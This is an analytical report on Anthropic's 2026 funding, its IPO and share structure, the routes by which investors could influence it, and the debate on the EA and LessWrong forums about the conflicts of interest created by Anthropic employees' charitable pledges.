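Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 policy paper that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It warned of an era of "authoritarian AI" and described how the Chinese Communist Party uses the technology to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack other countries. The paper did not mention that MGX had co-led Anthropic's February funding round, or that MGX had invested again, which Anthropic announced before the end of May.

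The Intercept's June 2026 investigation focused on this omission. It argued that much of what Anthropic condemned in China is also true of the United Arab Emirates, which bans political parties and has no free press or open elections. Dissidents there face torture, and speech that damages "national unity" can be punished by life imprisonment or death. The US State Department's human rights report for 2024 cites credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the repression of people abroad. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, gives the country 18 points out of 100.

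Much of the article covers the record of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs both MGX and G42, its other founding partner. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the Emirati government was secretly using a messaging app called ToTok for surveillance. In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, linked the app to Tahnoun through G42. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI had analyzed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government found suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX did not respond.

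The article's original finding was that both companies had apparently given staff access to Claude. This came from DNS data, the public records that connect website names to numerical addresses, which can't show how many people use Claude. Such access is still more troubling than the shareholding, because a customer gets to use the technology itself, whereas a shareholder receives a share of the profits, which a rich government can do without. If Anthropic is worried about what authoritarian governments will do with AI, it should care more about G42 as a customer than about MGX as an investor. How Anthropic enforces its usage rules at either company is not public.

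The Intercept conceded that Abu Dhabi's stake was probably "relatively small" and its influence limited, because MGX had bought in late. The conclusion about size is reasonable, since a 1% or 2% stake is small by most standards. But the reason is incomplete, because the article doesn't mention Mubadala's much earlier purchase.

Anthropic declined to comment, so it has not officially answered the charge of a double standard. In its defense, it had openly named MGX as an investor in February and again in May. The memo's distinction also still applies, because selling a few shares to Abu Dhabi is different from letting China buy the best chips. But the paper was about authoritarian governments in general as well as China. It could easily have disclosed in one sentence that one such government part-owned Anthropic, and readers might have judged it differently if they had known.

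Tokson also sees cynicism in AI companies' talk of national security. He thinks it is partly meant to avoid regulation, since the US government is likely to be more lenient with an industry it considers vital to beating China. He may be right about Anthropic, but taking Abu Dhabi's money is weak evidence of that motive, because a company that sincerely believed everything in the memo would have sold the same shares.

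It is unclear how much forum members discussed these purchases. The LessWrong contributor Mowshowitz published ten main takeaways from Anthropic's filing in October 2026, and none was about Gulf investors. Two were about who controls the company, and the people he named were its founders, employees and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

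## By what routes could investors influence Anthropic, and is there evidence that they have?

Outside investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and the two largest, Amazon and Google, have no ordinary votes. They could still influence the company, because it may want more of their money, runs its models on their computers, owes them large fixed sums, and has leaders whose own wealth rises with the share price. Critics have offered one specific case in which they say an investor changed Anthropic's lobbying, over a California bill in 2024, but the evidence for it is weak.

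### Votes

Investors with enough votes can replace a company's directors, who can replace its chief executive, but Anthropic's share structure makes this very hard. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains each of the company's five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
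| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the other three board seats, and the founders would still win it even if every Class N share had a vote. Going by the figures Zinner takes from the final prospectus (form 424B4), Amazon's 14.6% of the outstanding stock would then give it only about 7.3% of the general vote (14.6% of 49.9%), and Google's 13.4% would give it about 6.7%.

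Selling more stock doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote, but they can lose control in two ways. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their 50.1% is divided in the same proportions as the Class A vote. They also lose the 50.1% if their joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the three board seats, while the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

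Investors had more formal power in the years that most of the criticism covers. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the company wanted to insulate them from outside shareholders. According to Zinner, the trust has had its present right to elect four directors since February 2026. Before then, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a large enough majority of stockholders might be able to strip the trust of its powers, and that this threat alone could keep the trustees quiet. A later LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, withdrew a related worry about stockholders' right to enforce the trust agreement after someone explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware law.

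Anthropic had to ask its existing shareholders to approve the founders' new powers, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who planned to steer the company by voting would have had good reason to refuse, though they may have cared more about the profits from a listing.

One of Anthropic's seven directors comes from an investor. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, lists Yasmin Razavi as a director. She is a partner at Spark Capital, the venture capital firm that led Anthropic's $450 million funding round in 2023. A single director can see the company's plans and argue about them but can't decide anything alone.

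The claim that investors control Anthropic through votes is therefore weak, at least since the listing. But votes mainly determine who runs the company. Through the other routes, investors can affect what those people consider sensible or affordable, and the trustees are not well placed to notice that influence. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

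According to a LessWrong discussion of the trust, the trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and the company consults them on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. One commenter suggested that the trust also employ its own safety researcher, who would own no shares and whom Anthropic could not fire.

### Hope of future funding

The soft power that Amodei described in the memo is weaker when a company has other sources of money, and Anthropic now has many. It had close to $250 billion after the listing. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the next constraint on the growth of AI computing.

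Some of the money investors have promised Anthropic is still conditional. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement that let Anthropic ask Google for up to $20 billion more by December 2030. Access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer this part of the money if Anthropic misses the targets. Google bought shares at the listing, which reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion. Amazon offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion that become available as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones.

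Google's terms are the clearest written evidence of an investor rewarding Anthropic for commercial growth, but they probably haven't changed its behavior much. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets, and by the end of June 2026 it had not drawn any of the money. The $25 billion still on offer from the two companies is only about a tenth of the cash Anthropic had after the listing. The targets would matter more if Anthropic deliberately slowed down, because its revenue might then fall short just when it needed the money.

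Listing on the stock market has made Anthropic less dependent on any one fund and more dependent on its share price. Amodei could refuse a request from Qatar, but he could not stop thousands of shareholders from selling when growth slows. If the price falls, selling new shares raises less money, and paying staff in shares costs existing owners more.

### Supply contracts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. They could deliver late, serve other customers first or charge more when a contract ends. The technology analyst Nick Patience wrote on the day of the listing that using several suppliers protects Anthropic, but that the large cloud companies still gain considerable influence over its costs because they own most of the capacity. Anthropic is already short of computing power, which makes it harder to risk a dispute with its suppliers. In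 a November survey that Patience cited, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month, compared with 37% for ChatGPT.

Long contracts offer some protection, since a supplier that has committed capacity for years can't withdraw it at will. Anthropic is more exposed to SpaceX, from which it rents capacity that should cost about $3.1 billion a month once fully delivered. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after short initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX also owns xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. SpaceX doesn't appear to be a shareholder in Anthropic, so this is a supplier risk rather than an investor risk.

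Zinner points out in a later article that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Samin thinks he has found a case in which Anthropic served a supplier's interests anyway.

### Did Anthropic lobby for Amazon?

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. It would also have required companies that run large computing clusters, such as Amazon, to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Banks have similar duties, usually called "know your customer" rules.

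Samin alleges that Anthropic lobbied "very hard" against this section. He writes that the section was almost irrelevant to Anthropic and mattered because it affected Amazon.

The part of the allegation about motive is much weaker than the other part. Samin infers the motive from who would have borne the cost. He does not cite a request from Amazon, an internal message or a witness who heard Anthropic's leaders give this motive. Parts of his wider account of the lobbying also rest on unnamed sources.

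Anthropic does not seem to have answered the charge about Amazon. At the time, it said it wanted changes to the bill because it thought the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing safety measures while experts were still working out what those should be. A spokesperson also said the company wanted to "refocus the bill on frontier AI safety".

There are several other possible explanations:

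- **A general preference for a narrower bill.** By Samin's own account, Anthropic also opposed a new state agency, enforcement before any harm had occurred, and the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Amazon had no special interest in most of these.
- **Duplication.** In January 2024 the US Commerce Department had proposed its own rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers.
- **Anthropic's own interests.** The section also required cluster operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing, and Anthropic was such a customer.
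- **Persuasion.** Amazon may have convinced Anthropic that the rule was unworkable. That would be influence, but not the kind that comes from fear of losing money.

In August 2024, when the customer-identification rule was still in the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. That fits poorly with the idea that Amazon's interests decided Anthropic's position. Samin replies that the letter stopped short of formal support, which let Anthropic tell Amazon that it had not backed the bill and tell its staff that it more or less had. He may be right, but this is another inference about motive. The allegation is plausible enough to justify asking Anthropic about it, but it does not establish Samin's conclusion that the company had already given in to an investor.

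### Fixed spending and the promise to be able to pause

Large fixed bills put pressure on a company even if its investors ask for nothing. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". These minimums total $276 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach.

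So far this arrangement has worked in Anthropic's favor. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% a year later, because sales had grown faster than the costs it had agreed to in advance. If sales slumped, those costs would take up a larger share of revenue again.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed this danger in October 2023. The company promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" or a long delay before releasing a new model, if either proved necessary. Customers would have kept access to existing models. Later versions of the policy left the promise out, and according to Samin, Anthropic neither announced the removal nor listed it among the changes.

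Anthropic could afford to stop training for a year even if it sold nothing, because its $250 billion of cash is more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. A long pause would be harder to afford. If Anthropic stopped training new models until the end of 2030, about four years, and kept selling its existing ones at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, sales would bring in $272 billion. Adding its cash and subtracting the $451.6 billion of commitments due by then leaves about $70 billion for four years of salaries and other expenses. If customers left for newer models and sales fell by half, Anthropic would be about $66 billion short before paying any of those expenses.

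Anthropic could reduce the bill somewhat by giving SpaceX notice, which could free it from both agreements by the end of May 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Avoiding the $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or open to termination would save little in the first year, because only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027.

The calculation depends mostly on whether customers would stay, and they would have less reason to leave if every lab paused together. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants most such measures to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic may sincerely hold this view for safety reasons, since a pause by one company might only let another take the lead. An industry-wide pause is also the only kind of long pause that Anthropic could easily afford under its contracts.

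There is no evidence that an investor asked Anthropic to remove the promise. Anthropic's current bills can't have been the direct cause either, because it signed many of its largest contracts after Samin reported the removal. The order of events is still awkward for the company, because it dropped a promise to keep a pause affordable and then took on the kind of obligations that the promise should have made it hesitate to accept.

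### Shares owned by founders and staff

Anthropic's founders also have a personal financial reason to want what investors want. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price of $83. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $2 billion before the donations and $400 million after them.

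The pledge reduces a founder's personal interest in the share price, but someone who plans to spend $16 billion on good causes still has an admirable reason to want it to become $20 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The charities this money eventually supports will have the same reason to hope the company keeps growing.

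Employees' shares could also affect the trust's control of the board. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, a majority of one. 凤凰网 explains that for one of those four seats, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval when the trust appoints a director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of employees. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of them have a financial stake in Anthropic, while the trustees have none.

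Staff could also use that vote to defend the company's mission. Samin credits pressure from employees with making Anthropic less hostile to SB 1047. No such vote seems to have taken place yet. There is also no direct evidence that any founder made a particular decision to protect the share price, though such evidence would be hard to find even if one had, because people are often unaware of how their interests affect their judgment.

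### When Anthropic gave up money

Anthropic has sometimes acted against its commercial interests. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field. The delay may have cost Anthropic a great deal, though nobody can say how much. It happened before Amazon and Google invested, so it doesn't contradict critics who think investment changed the company.

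Anthropic also voluntarily gave up substantial revenue in September 2025, when it decided to stop serving Chinese-owned companies. Amodei later put the loss at several hundred million dollars, at a time when annualized revenue was about $5 billion. The decision did have some benefits for Anthropic, since it kept Claude away from Chinese competitors and fitted the company's case for export controls.

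The dispute with the Pentagon involved a larger risk. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, it had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, less than 2% of its annualized revenue at the time. But the supply-chain-risk designation that followed also threatened its sales to the many companies that do business with the military. These companies include Amazon and Google, so the refusal also created a problem for Anthropic's largest shareholders.

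A federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic could not have counted on that ruling in February. The refusal helped the company commercially by winning public sympathy and probably by helping it keep staff who would have hated the alternative. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably have looked for a compromise. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will defy a powerful customer over a principle it has stated publicly. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would defy investors, because the Pentagon owned no shares and the principle was already famous.

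Nvidia is a better test of how Anthropic treats an investor. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also depended on Nvidia's chips for part of its computing. Two months later at Davos, while Nvidia was trying to sell advanced AI chips to China, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic benefits from limits on Chinese AI companies, but a company anxious to please its investors would at least have been less outspoken.

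There is no comparable public case of Anthropic refusing something that Amazon or Google wanted. A refusal would be stronger evidence of its independence, because both companies have invested more than Nvidia and supply more of Anthropic's computing. But any refusal would probably have happened in private, as would any concession.

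## How did the forums react to the 2026 funding rounds and the stock market listing?

By 2026, forum members were talking less about who was buying Anthropic's shares and more about the shares its founders and employees had promised to give away. Members disagreed about how to prepare for these donations. A few argued that the community now had a conflict of interest whenever it discussed the company.

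### How much have the founders and staff promised?

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) values these pledges at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned roughly 1.8% of Anthropic. That stake was worth about $6.8 billion at February's $380 billion valuation, and 80% of it is a little under $5.5 billion. Transformer rounded this down to $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven.

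The prospectus later made a better estimate possible. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts the founders' combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge is worth about $1.35 billion for every dollar of the share price.

| Date and basis | Founders' shares | 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, $380 billion valuation | About $47 billion | $37.8 billion |
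| October 2026, latest private price | $99.3 billion | $79.4 billion |
| 18 November 2026, offer price of $83 | About $140 billion | $112 billion |
| 23 November 2026, closing price of $87.64 | About $148 billion | About $118 billion |

The company's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the listing, while the value of the pledge only tripled. The founders' shares make up about 9.3% of the 18.14 billion shares used to calculate the $1.5 trillion figure, but the Forbes estimate implied 12.6%. Anthropic had issued new shares in between, and Forbes may have left out some of the shares promised to other people.

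Employees have also made pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in a donation program in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for each that newer employees give. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must come from employees who get the three-to-one match.

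The company has also put 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported was the offer price. If the share price reached $124.50 and the board added the full 2%, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 50% more, so the fund's value would more than double. Anyone hoping for a grant from the fund therefore gains even more from a rising share price than an ordinary shareholder does.

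At the offer price, the fund, the staff pledges and the company's match come to about $136 billion. The founders' pledge brings the total to nearly $250 billion. For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

These sums are not yet certain. The prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may have to wait up to a year before selling shares, and most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of theirs until spring 2027. It is also unclear how much will go to the forums' favorite causes. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. Pollard reports that at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings program for children.

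### From the timing of donations to conflicts of interest

Discussion on the EA Forum began before the 2026 rounds. In early December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reasoned that if a lot of Anthropic money was about to reach the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good before it arrived than after. In his example, $100,000 would add 9% to that year's available funding but only 1% to the next year's, which implies growth from about $1.1 million to $10 million. He decided he should probably give more that year.

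A few days later, *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) asked what the money would do to the community itself. By mid-March 2026 the post had 211 karma and 53 comments. In 2022, effective altruists had started to argue about how sudden wealth was changing their movement, but then FTX collapsed and most of the wealth was lost. The post tries to resume that argument before the next windfall. jenn worried that showy spending attracts people who are more interested in glamour and travel than in doing good, and that this problem had never gone away.

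A commenter was more worried about the donors' connection to the AI industry than about "some university student scamming a free trip". The commenter wrote that most people are reluctant to criticize their funders, including those they expect to fund them next year. Members might stop writing in favor of a pause in AI development to avoid irritating new funders. Grantmakers might stop recommending pause campaigns to their other clients. Critics could also portray organizations that took the money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders, whether or not the money had changed what they did.

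The commenter limited the problem to donors who still worked at a leading AI company or had much of their wealth in AI shares, excluding people who had left and sold their shares. The distinction is useful because it separates donors who made money from Anthropic in the past from those who still stand to lose money if regulators slow it down.

Another member replied that they were "pretty shocked" that people had mostly discussed the timing of donations and not the "earth shattering conflicts of interest". The member said people in the community lived in group houses and went to parties with AI company employees, and suspected that many had also put much of their savings into AI stocks. They admitted feeling happier when their investments rose by 3% than when they heard that dangerous AI might be further away, and thought that members should start disclosing what they owned.

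This member also believed that a listed Anthropic would have a duty to maximize profits. That is too strong, because the directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its stated purpose. But the complaint about priorities was fair. Even in this thread, the longest exchange that followed was about how soon AI will surpass human intelligence, and the person arguing the other side said they had meant to answer only that point.

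Someone had made the general argument in a different thread, replying to a member who estimated that people sympathetic to effective altruism held $5 billion to more than $30 billion in Anthropic shares. The reply argued that a movement with so much at stake in Anthropic might go easy on the company, be extra hard on OpenAI, or tilt its policy proposals in Anthropic's favor. None of this requires dishonesty. People who think Anthropic is the most careful lab would do some of it anyway, which makes bias hard to tell apart from honest opinion.

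### "We aren't ready for it"

In April 2026, Sophie argued in the EA Forum post *The Anthropic IPO is coming. We aren't ready for it* that AI safety was about to receive more money than it could spend well, because only about 30 to 60 people seriously evaluated grants in the field. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 after tripling its staff, and a member of the organization thought the quality of its grants had stayed about the same. Sophie took this to mean that good projects had gone unfunded because nobody was available to assess them.

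Sophie also thought the field depended too heavily on one funder. More than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Coefficient Giving. The foundation had stopped funding several kinds of work, and the law limits its ability to pay for lobbying. Sophie wanted new donors to hire advisers who disagreed with Coefficient Giving about what was most dangerous, so that the whole field would not repeat one organization's mistakes.

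Catherio, who works at Anthropic, objected to the claim that the company was going to list. Catherio wrote that companies often prepare for listings that never happen, and that only the finance team's inner circle could know whether Anthropic would list. Catherio advised the movement to get ready for a listing but not treat it as certain. Another member cited a prediction market with the chance of a listing within a year at about 75%, and Sophie added a note to the post. Anthropic listed seven months later. Catherio's advice was still right at the time, because a one in four chance of no listing is large for anyone deciding whether to quit a job.

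A commenter recalled that when FTX's charitable fund appeared, AI safety suddenly had perhaps twice as much money, and people left well-paid jobs to start new organizations. Months later the fund was gone, and more applicants were competing for the amount that had been available before it. The commenter guessed that hundreds of people might have made career decisions they regretted. Kaufman pointed out to Transformer one important difference from FTX. If Anthropic failed, donations from legitimately earned shares would not have to be returned, whereas some FTX grants were.

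The harshest warning came from a commenter named Geoffrey, who considered Anthropic as reckless as its rivals. He predicted that donors would use the new money to support what he called the "Anthropic Model of AI safety", which is based on the assumptions that researchers can solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI and that building more capable models helps them do so. He expected donors who believe this to pay for technical researchers, but not for campaigns to shut down the development of superhuman AI or shame its developers. He argued that if the assumptions are wrong, the research does harm by reassuring the public and lawmakers while the companies carry on.

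Sophie broadly agreed about where the money would go, but thought the research was worth doing even if the problem might have no solution. In a follow-up post, Sophie urged individual donors to stop giving to safety research and instead support lobbying and advocacy groups, which were much shorter of money.

The donations so far only partly support Geoffrey's view. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety regulation, according to Transformer. Canelakes reports that the company itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. So Anthropic money does fund politics, including politics that some AI companies dislike. But Geoffrey wanted to stop the development of superhuman AI, and there is no sign of Anthropic money funding that goal. Anthropic has also ruled out using the Public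 Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This prevents the company from using its charity to buy political influence, but it also means that groups lobbying for a halt would have to find money elsewhere.

Another concern was how charities would behave towards new donors. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* describes an employee who works 60 to 80 hours a week and wonders who at a house party wants money. It advises people who do not work for a fund to apply for funding instead of pitching Anthropic staff directly. This would spare the donors a lot of trouble, but it would also give more power to the few organizations that already decide most grants, which Sophie wanted to avoid.

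### Reactions to the prospectus and the listing

Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, saw "apocalyptic warnings" in the same document. Shultz was probably comparing it with an ordinary company's filing, where any mention of the end of the world would stand out, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

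Moskovitz, who had been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, responded to the listing by telling The New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and the other leading companies should slow down, a worry he had already expressed in several social media posts. A spokesman said that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars at the time of the listing. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

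In September 2023, a defender of Anthropic on the EA Forum cited Moskovitz's support as a reason to judge the company less harshly. By that reasoning, his unease should now count against it. His statement is also more credible than his earlier support, because he had since given up his personal stake and gained little by criticizing the company on the day it went public. But he did not say that investing had been a mistake, and he criticized all the leading AI companies, not just Anthropic.

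Forum members paid surprisingly little attention to the Times article. Jacobine (2026) shared it on both forums in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, and the LessWrong version had an early score of 6 karma and no comments. Many members may have read the article elsewhere, and some already knew about the couple's share transfer because a commenter had mentioned it in jenn's thread almost a year before. That commenter thought the transfer resolved the couple's own conflict of interest but might create one for whoever received the shares. Outsiders can't check whether it did while the recipient is secret.

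Commentators outside the forums were more interested in the new millionaires. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, suspects that some will find moral reasons to spend the money on themselves, since people easily convince themselves that a luxury serves the general good if it helps them recruit other rich people. Stock also retells a former employee's account of being asked in an Anthropic job interview to commit two thirds of his shares to charity, without being able to tell whether the offer depended on his answer. Unlike the founders' pledges, the donation program gives some protection against people changing their minds, because employees can't take back shares they have put into a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charity.

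Shultz has nearly the opposite fear, that effective altruists will give the money away according to their own strange calculations because they think they know better than everyone else. He also accuses Dario and Daniela Amodei of hiding their ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, but her 2017 wedding website described the couple as "excited about effective altruism". Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes less familiar causes that might benefit, including wild animal welfare. A reader of the Transformer article found much of this worry absurd. The reader pointed out that charities that save lives might be about to receive billions, yet people were troubled that the donors had relied on someone else's research to choose them.

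### Could the money silence critics?

Donors can discourage criticism without threatening anyone. Suppose a research group spends $5 million a year, gets $3 million of it from Anthropic employees, and has written a report that makes the company look careless. If the report has a one in ten chance of driving those donors away, the expected loss is $300,000. The group's director will probably worry more about the worst case, which is losing 60% of the budget and most of the staff. The director might soften the report or choose a different subject next year, so outsiders would see a slightly milder report or none at all.

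The commenter in jenn's thread who raised the conflict of interest also proposed several safeguards, which the same example can illustrate. If the group capped funding from people in the AI industry at 20% of its budget, it could lose at most $1 million, which it could survive. But it would have to find the other $2 million elsewhere or do less. Longer grants, with some independent protection against a donor refusing to renew them, would give it time to replace the money. Other donors could pay specifically for critical work on AI companies. The commenter thought that groups working on especially sensitive questions should refuse large gifts from the industry altogether.

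The commenter also wanted organizations to disclose how much of their funding came from people in the industry, and someone replied that this was the "bare minimum". Disclosure lets readers take the director's fear of losing $3 million into account when they judge the report, but it does nothing to reduce that fear. It also takes little effort. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, discloses this several times in its own article.

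The large number of potential donors reduces the danger. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and if half of them donate, there would be more than 2,600 donors, who may disagree with one another. A group with hundreds of small donors is harder to intimidate than one that depends on a single foundation, as much of the field does now. But much of this benefit would disappear if the employees all relied on the same few advisers. Many of them also share a workplace, a worldview and a financial interest in Anthropic's share price, so a report that offends one may offend most.

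*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post about this kind of influence, concedes that a community may just be funding what it believes in, and that it is hard to say when this becomes capture. A reasonable test is whether donors would keep funding a group whose honest findings cost Anthropic money. If so, they are supporting research they believe in, but if they would fund it only while its findings suited the company, the group is not independent, even if everyone involved is sincere.

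The test matters most for organizations that check Anthropic's own safety claims. The February 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends outside reviewers and requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

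There is little evidence on whether criticism has declined. Nobody seems to have counted critical posts or reports before and after people began to expect the money, and there is no documented case of a group dropping a criticism to please Anthropic's donors. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has come closest to a specific accusation. She has said publicly that Coefficient Giving does not fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving may instead think that the group's campaigns don't work, and Elmore has an interest in the matter because she applied for the money and didn't get it.

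Open criticism has continued. Readers gave jenn's post a high score, Geoffrey called Anthropic reckless in a comment on a post about its future donations, and Moskovitz, whose foundation pays for much of the field, told the company to slow down. His example may reassure groups that depend on him that they can criticize Anthropic without losing their grants. But the people who speak out are mostly those who risk little by doing so, and if the argument is right, people with more at risk will stay silent. Staff at small nonprofits that hope for a grant in 2027 have the most reason to keep quiet, and forum readers can't see what they decided not to write.

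The next two years should provide better evidence, because some groups will take the money and others, like METR, will refuse much of it. If the two kinds of group were about equally critical of Anthropic before the donations but differ afterward, the donations will be a likely cause. Researchers would have to record how critical each group is before the spring, when most of the employees' shares become available.

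## Did opinion on the forums follow the valuation?

Nobody seems to have tracked how forum members felt about Anthropic from 2023 to 2026, so it is hard to test the idea that they turned against the company as its valuation rose. The scores of individual threads give the idea little support. When Anthropic was worth about $18 billion, members were already arguing in detail about how investors would affect it. Of the critical posts with known scores, the highest-scoring one appeared when the company was worth $61.5 billion, about 4% of its value at the listing. The few polls are too small, or too vague about Anthropic, to settle the question.

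### The threads and the price

That post was burner2's *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025). Daniela Amodei and an early employee, Amanda Askell, had told WIRED in effect that the company had little to do with effective altruism. burner2 listed evidence to the contrary, including the backgrounds of the three people then on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of whom ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. The post appeared in the same month as the $61.5 billion round, but it criticized Anthropic's honesty, not the round.

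Three other threads with known scores had different purposes. *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* was a LessWrong poll held after the release of Claude 3 in March 2024. Carlsmith (2025) explained his decision to join the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Kaufman discussed when to donate in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*

The table lists these and other threads with Anthropic's latest valuation at the time. The stance is a rough judgment of each opening post, or of the discussion if the post only shared news or a poll. A dash means no count was found.

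| Date | Thread | Stance towards Anthropic | Karma | Comments | Count read | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon's investment (EA Forum) | Divided, many worried | – | – | – | $4.6 billion (press reports) |
| March 2024 | *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* (LessWrong) | Divided | 53 | – | When 13 people had voted | About $18 billion (press reports) |
| 30 March 2025 | burner2 (EA Forum) | Critical | 314 | 89 | 15 March 2026 | $61.5 billion |
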